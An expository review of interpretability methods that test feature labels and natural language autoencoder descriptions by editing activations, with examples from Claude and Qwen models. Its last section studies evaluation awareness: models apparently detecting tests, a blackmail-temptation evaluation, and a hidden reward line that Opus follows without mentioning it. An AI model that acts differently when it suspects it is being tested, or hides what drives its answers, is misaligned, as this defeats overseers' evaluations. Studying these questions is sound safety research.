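*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of this kind. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have reached the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or memorised it from similar sentences. To find out which, the researchers trained a transcoder with 30 million features as a more readable substitute for part of the model, and labelled the features involved. In the substitute, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features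 for capitals to produce "Austin".

They then analysed the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features alone made it name other state capitals, and suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give words that were not capitals. The researchers had fixed their labels before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

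The result did not depend on how well the labels scored on other tests. If the "Texas" features had represented something else, swapping them for the "California" features probably would not have produced the capital of California.

However, the features belong to the substitute, and Šekrst and Geld point out that a substitute can match a model's outputs while working differently inside. They still consider the Dallas test the best standard available, because the original model produced the answer "Sacramento", and a misleading substitute would tend to predict effects that don't occur in the original. Lindsey and colleagues also found that a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operates alongside the two-step route, so "the model works out the state first" is true but incomplete. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

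### Labels based on a feature's effects

The labels in the Dallas test predicted what the features would do to the output. Most labels describe only the inputs that activate a feature, and Huang and colleagues found that neurons with high-scoring labels often lacked the effects those labels implied. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues therefore based labels on features' effects on the output in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). One of their features is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

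Their simpler method, VocabProj, calculates

**w** = *W* · LayerNorm(**v**),

where **v** is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and *W* is the matrix that turns the model's last activation into a score for every token. A language model then writes a label from the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The other method, TokenChange, amplifies the feature while the target model reads 32 random texts, and records which tokens' scores change most. Only TokenChange intervenes in the running model.

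One study tested labels against the model's output by amplifying the labelled feature, and separately two random features, while the model continued openings such as "I think". A judge then picked which of the three sets of text matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For one group of sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with labels written from inputs and 57% with VocabProj labels. Labels written from inputs were generally better at predicting which sentences would activate a feature. Combining evidence from inputs and outputs worked best, beating the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points on both tests for Gemma.

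Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41% of features, described different aspects that made sense together for 23%, and had no clear relation for 13%. For the remaining 23%, the output label was more general. The researchers also used output evidence to write prompts for 1,850 features that had never been active in a large collection of text, and these prompts activated nearly a third of the features.

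The output test is fairly coarse. Since the rival texts come from random features, a label can pass if it is only roughly right about the subject, as it can with a shuffled baseline. The researchers also did not distinguish concepts that a feature promotes from those it suppresses, so a feature that makes talk of war less likely could be labeled "war". Labels built from tokens are also poorly suited to features that track something like position in the text.

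### From an edited description to an edited activation

A natural language autoencoder makes interventions easy to set up, because its reconstructor can turn any text into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take a description *z*, edit it to get *z*′, and pass both through the reconstructor *R*. The difference between the two results,

Δ = *R*(*z*′) − *R*(*z*),

is the change that the edit asks for. They add it to the real activation *h* at the same token:

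*h*(new) = *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*, and *α* sets the size of the change relative to that length. The target model then continues from the new activation.

In the greyhound example, *h* was (2, 1, 3, 0), or 2 parts "dogs" and 1 part "racing". Let the direction (0, 0, 1, 1) stand for cats, and suppose someone edits "a dog race" to "a cat race". If the reconstructor returns equal parts of the animal and "racing", scaled to length 1, then

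Δ = (0, 0.41, 0.82, 0.41) − (0.41, 0.41, 0.82, 0) = (−0.41, 0, 0, 0.41).

With *α* = 0.5, the new activation is (0.68, 1, 3, 1.32). It contains 0.68 parts "dogs", 1 part "racing" and 1.32 parts "cats", so the edit has replaced most of "dogs" with "cats" and left "racing" unchanged. Adding a difference also preserves whatever *h* contained that the description left out, which would be lost if *R*(*z*′) replaced *h*.

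Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a prompt for which Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhyme. Given a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku ends the second line with "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the line break, before the second line begins. When Opus 4.6 received the same prompt, its NLA description at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description, then added the resulting vector at the line break only.

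At strengths of 0.5 and above, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers count about half of the attempts as successes. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely had no effect on Opus. On Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse" when the researchers used an NLA for the layer where the earlier work had located the plan. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence against a description, because the layer may be wrong or the reconstruction poor.

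The edited description also named the new answer, "mouse". Adding "mouse" to an activation might make a model more likely to write that word whether or not it had planned a rhyme. The disappearance of "rabbit" doesn't show that the model had planned a rhyme, since making "mouse" likely enough would displace any other ending.

### From reward to penalty

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, with a system prompt containing a line of code that rewarded even numbers. Opus always gave an odd number without that line and almost always gave an even one with it. Opus never mentioned the reward, but the NLA descriptions did.

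The researchers edited the descriptions at the code's closing bracket to say that even numbers were penalised. They averaged the vectors from five descriptions, added the result at that token, and repeated this ten times with new descriptions. Odd answers became much more common, although the edit didn't mention any odd number or the word "odd". A random vector had less effect, and every answer was still a number.

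The random vector is a control, needed because any large change to an activation can disrupt a network. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) tests whether one direction controls the language a model writes in, and for this reason it also tries random vectors of the same length as the real intervention. If the random vectors have less effect, the direction of the change matters, not only its size.

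But the control does not rule out the possibility that the edit merely erased the information about the reward, since Opus also gives odd numbers whenever it lacks that information. A random vector would probably leave the information intact, because it is nearly at right angles to any particular direction. Changing the description to "neither odd nor even numbers are rewarded" would help show whether Opus responded to the penalty or only to the loss of the reward. The behaviour also changed with the size of the reward and small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

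Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured Opus's hidden belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and acts like an added line in the prompt. Someone who typed "even numbers are penalised" into the prompt would also expect more odd answers, but would learn little from them about what Opus had believed before. On this reading, the experiment shows that the state at that token influences the answer, but not whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, since all of these could respond to the vector in the same way. This objection applies less to the Dallas test, because suppressing the existing features, without adding anything, also changed the answer as the labels predicted.

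### Two edits with different meanings

A random vector has no meaning, so a different edit of the same description is a stricter control. Vitenko (2026) used this control in *VERS* with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers. Such models often stop to recheck earlier work in paragraphs that begin "Wait". The last paragraph of an NLA description usually predicts what comes next, so Vitenko replaced it with one of two fixed texts. The doubt edit predicts "Wait, let me double-check that," and the continue edit predicts the next step of the solution.

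Vitenko applied each edit once, at a low strength (*α* = 0.25), at 200 paragraph breaks that had originally come before an ordinary paragraph and 200 that had come before "Wait". The table shows how often the next paragraph opened with doubt:

| Position of the break | No change | Random vector | Doubt edit | Continue edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an ordinary paragraph | 8.8% | 6.5% | 35.1% | 6.5% |
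| Before "Wait" | 96.5% | 94.1% | 96.7% | 74.2% |

The doubt edit quadrupled doubt where it was rare, and the continue edit reduced it where it was nearly certain. In both places, the other edit did about as little as the random vector, so the effect depended on the text's content. The edits worked even though the NLA was poor at rebuilding activations from reasoning text, with an FVE of 0.30 compared with 0.63 on web and chat text. The low strength mattered because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt. As with "mouse", though, the doubt edit contained "Wait", one of the words counted as doubt.

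Vitenko also averaged the continue edits from 35 places in one solution into a single direction and added it at paragraph breaks in new problems. On GSM8K, a standard set of school math problems, adding this direction shortened the model's output by 46% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. In a separate run on easier GSM8K problems, random vectors of the same magnitude did not shorten the output.

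A direction averaged from doubt edits at the same 35 places did not measurably increase doubt at any of three strengths. Subtracting the continue direction at the lowest strength nearly doubled the number of doubting paragraphs, from 28.7 to 53.2 per answer. The two averaged directions were almost at right angles, although a reader would take "continue" and "double-check" as opposites. Vitenko suggests that the doubt edits may have added little because the model was already about to express doubt at all 35 places. So an edit's wording predicts its effect only roughly, and the effect can depend on what the activation already contains.

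### What a successful edit supports

A successful edit doesn't show that the rest of the description is accurate. The description that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited to turn the rabbit into a mouse also contained the line about a white jacket, which appears nowhere in the prompt. Steering with the edit still worked, because both reconstructions included the jacket, so its contribution largely cancelled out.

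A successful edit may not even support the claim it changes. Vitenko did not test whether the verbalizer's descriptions were necessary, and notes that the reconstructor might produce a similar direction from two handwritten texts, one about checking and one about continuing. If so, the steering would show that the reconstructor can turn English into effective vectors, which is useful but isn't evidence that the original description was true. Researchers could check this by making the same edit to a description of an unrelated activation. If changing "rabbit" to "mouse" worked just as well there, the original success would provide little support for the description at the line break.

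The formula can also hide how little an edit changes the reconstruction. It divides Δ by its own length, so changes of length 0.001 and 0.5 produce vectors of the same size. Editing a claim that barely affects the reconstruction could therefore still steer the model strongly. Reporting the original length of Δ would reveal this.

Šekrst and Geld propose a procedure for testing claims about what a state is for. Someone edits only that claim and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, they mark the claim as unverified. If it does, they steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts. For a description stating that the model is deciding to soften bad news, they might change "soften" to "state bluntly" and look for blunter replies. Few claims may reach the second stage, since Dingeto found that reversing a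 specific claim about the text noticeably changed the reconstruction only about 2% of the time. Many descriptions also don't state a testable cause.

Edits can still expose a private code that reconstruction scores cannot detect. If the code swaps "dog" and "cat", for example, a reader who changes "a cat race" to "a dog race" will expect the model to write more about dogs, but the added vector will push it towards cats. The mouse experiment is therefore fair evidence that Anthropic's reconstructor gave "mouse" roughly its ordinary meaning.

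### Changing what the model reads

For some descriptions, there is no agreement on what effect an edit should have. If a description states that Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested, changing that suspicion might alter its behaviour in many ways or not at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should affect the suspicion and checked whether the descriptions changed too.

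The researchers first compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. Descriptions mentioned testing in 2 of 50 coding transcripts from inside Anthropic, and both were about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4% as the approximate level of noise and found rates above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, Opus never mentioned a test in its own output.

Next, the researchers added or subtracted a direction for being tested, which they computed as the difference between the model's activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested and on a matched control prompt. Adding the direction made mentions of testing in the descriptions more common on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it made them rarer. In separate transcripts from three safety evaluations, stronger subtraction steadily reduced both these mentions and Opus's own statements that it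 was being tested.

Finally, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. Mentions of testing fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These results show that the measure moves in the right direction, but not that its values are accurate. A single mention among the 50 sampled tokens was enough to flag a transcript, so the rate depends on how many tokens are sampled. If mentions were equally likely at every token, sampling 200 tokens would have raised a rate of 20% to 59%. The measure was clearly too low on an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer. Opus's output stated a suspicion of being tested more often than the descriptions mentioned one, and even the descriptions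 of tokens next to those statements did not mention it.

Šekrst and Geld object that a state tracking artificial-looking prompts would pass the same tests, and research on probes supports this objection. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) warns that a probe for evaluation awareness may score well by detecting a benchmark's layout, though it tested only linear probes on one Llama model. This explanation is hard to rule out for the rewritten chemistry question because the rewrite both removed the lettered options and added a believable situation. Anthropic also included a harder comparison, using real conversations that its filters had flagged as harmful, which can resemble safety tests. The descriptions rarely mentioned testing there either, so alarming content alone does not explain such mentions.

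Adding the testing direction isn't conclusive either. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that directions built from two wordings of the same idea agree much less than directions built from one wording with different examples. The direction in Anthropic's test may therefore partly represent the sentence used to produce it, and a description that mentioned testing might only reflect that sentence's content. Bazzani and Mossing could more easily check the concepts they added to Qwen3-8B. They dropped "xylophones" because adding its direction did not make the model talk about xylophones. The nearest equivalent for evaluation awareness is the drop in Opus's own statements about being tested, which shows that the direction affects more than the NLA.

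Varying format and context separately would be a better test. Researchers could give Opus real users' questions laid out like a benchmark, and benchmark questions written like ordinary messages. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that a paired design of this kind recovered a signal of context from probes that otherwise mostly tracked format. If NLA descriptions mentioned testing whenever the layout looked like a benchmark, even for real users' questions, "the model believes it is being tested" would be the wrong translation of the network's internal state.
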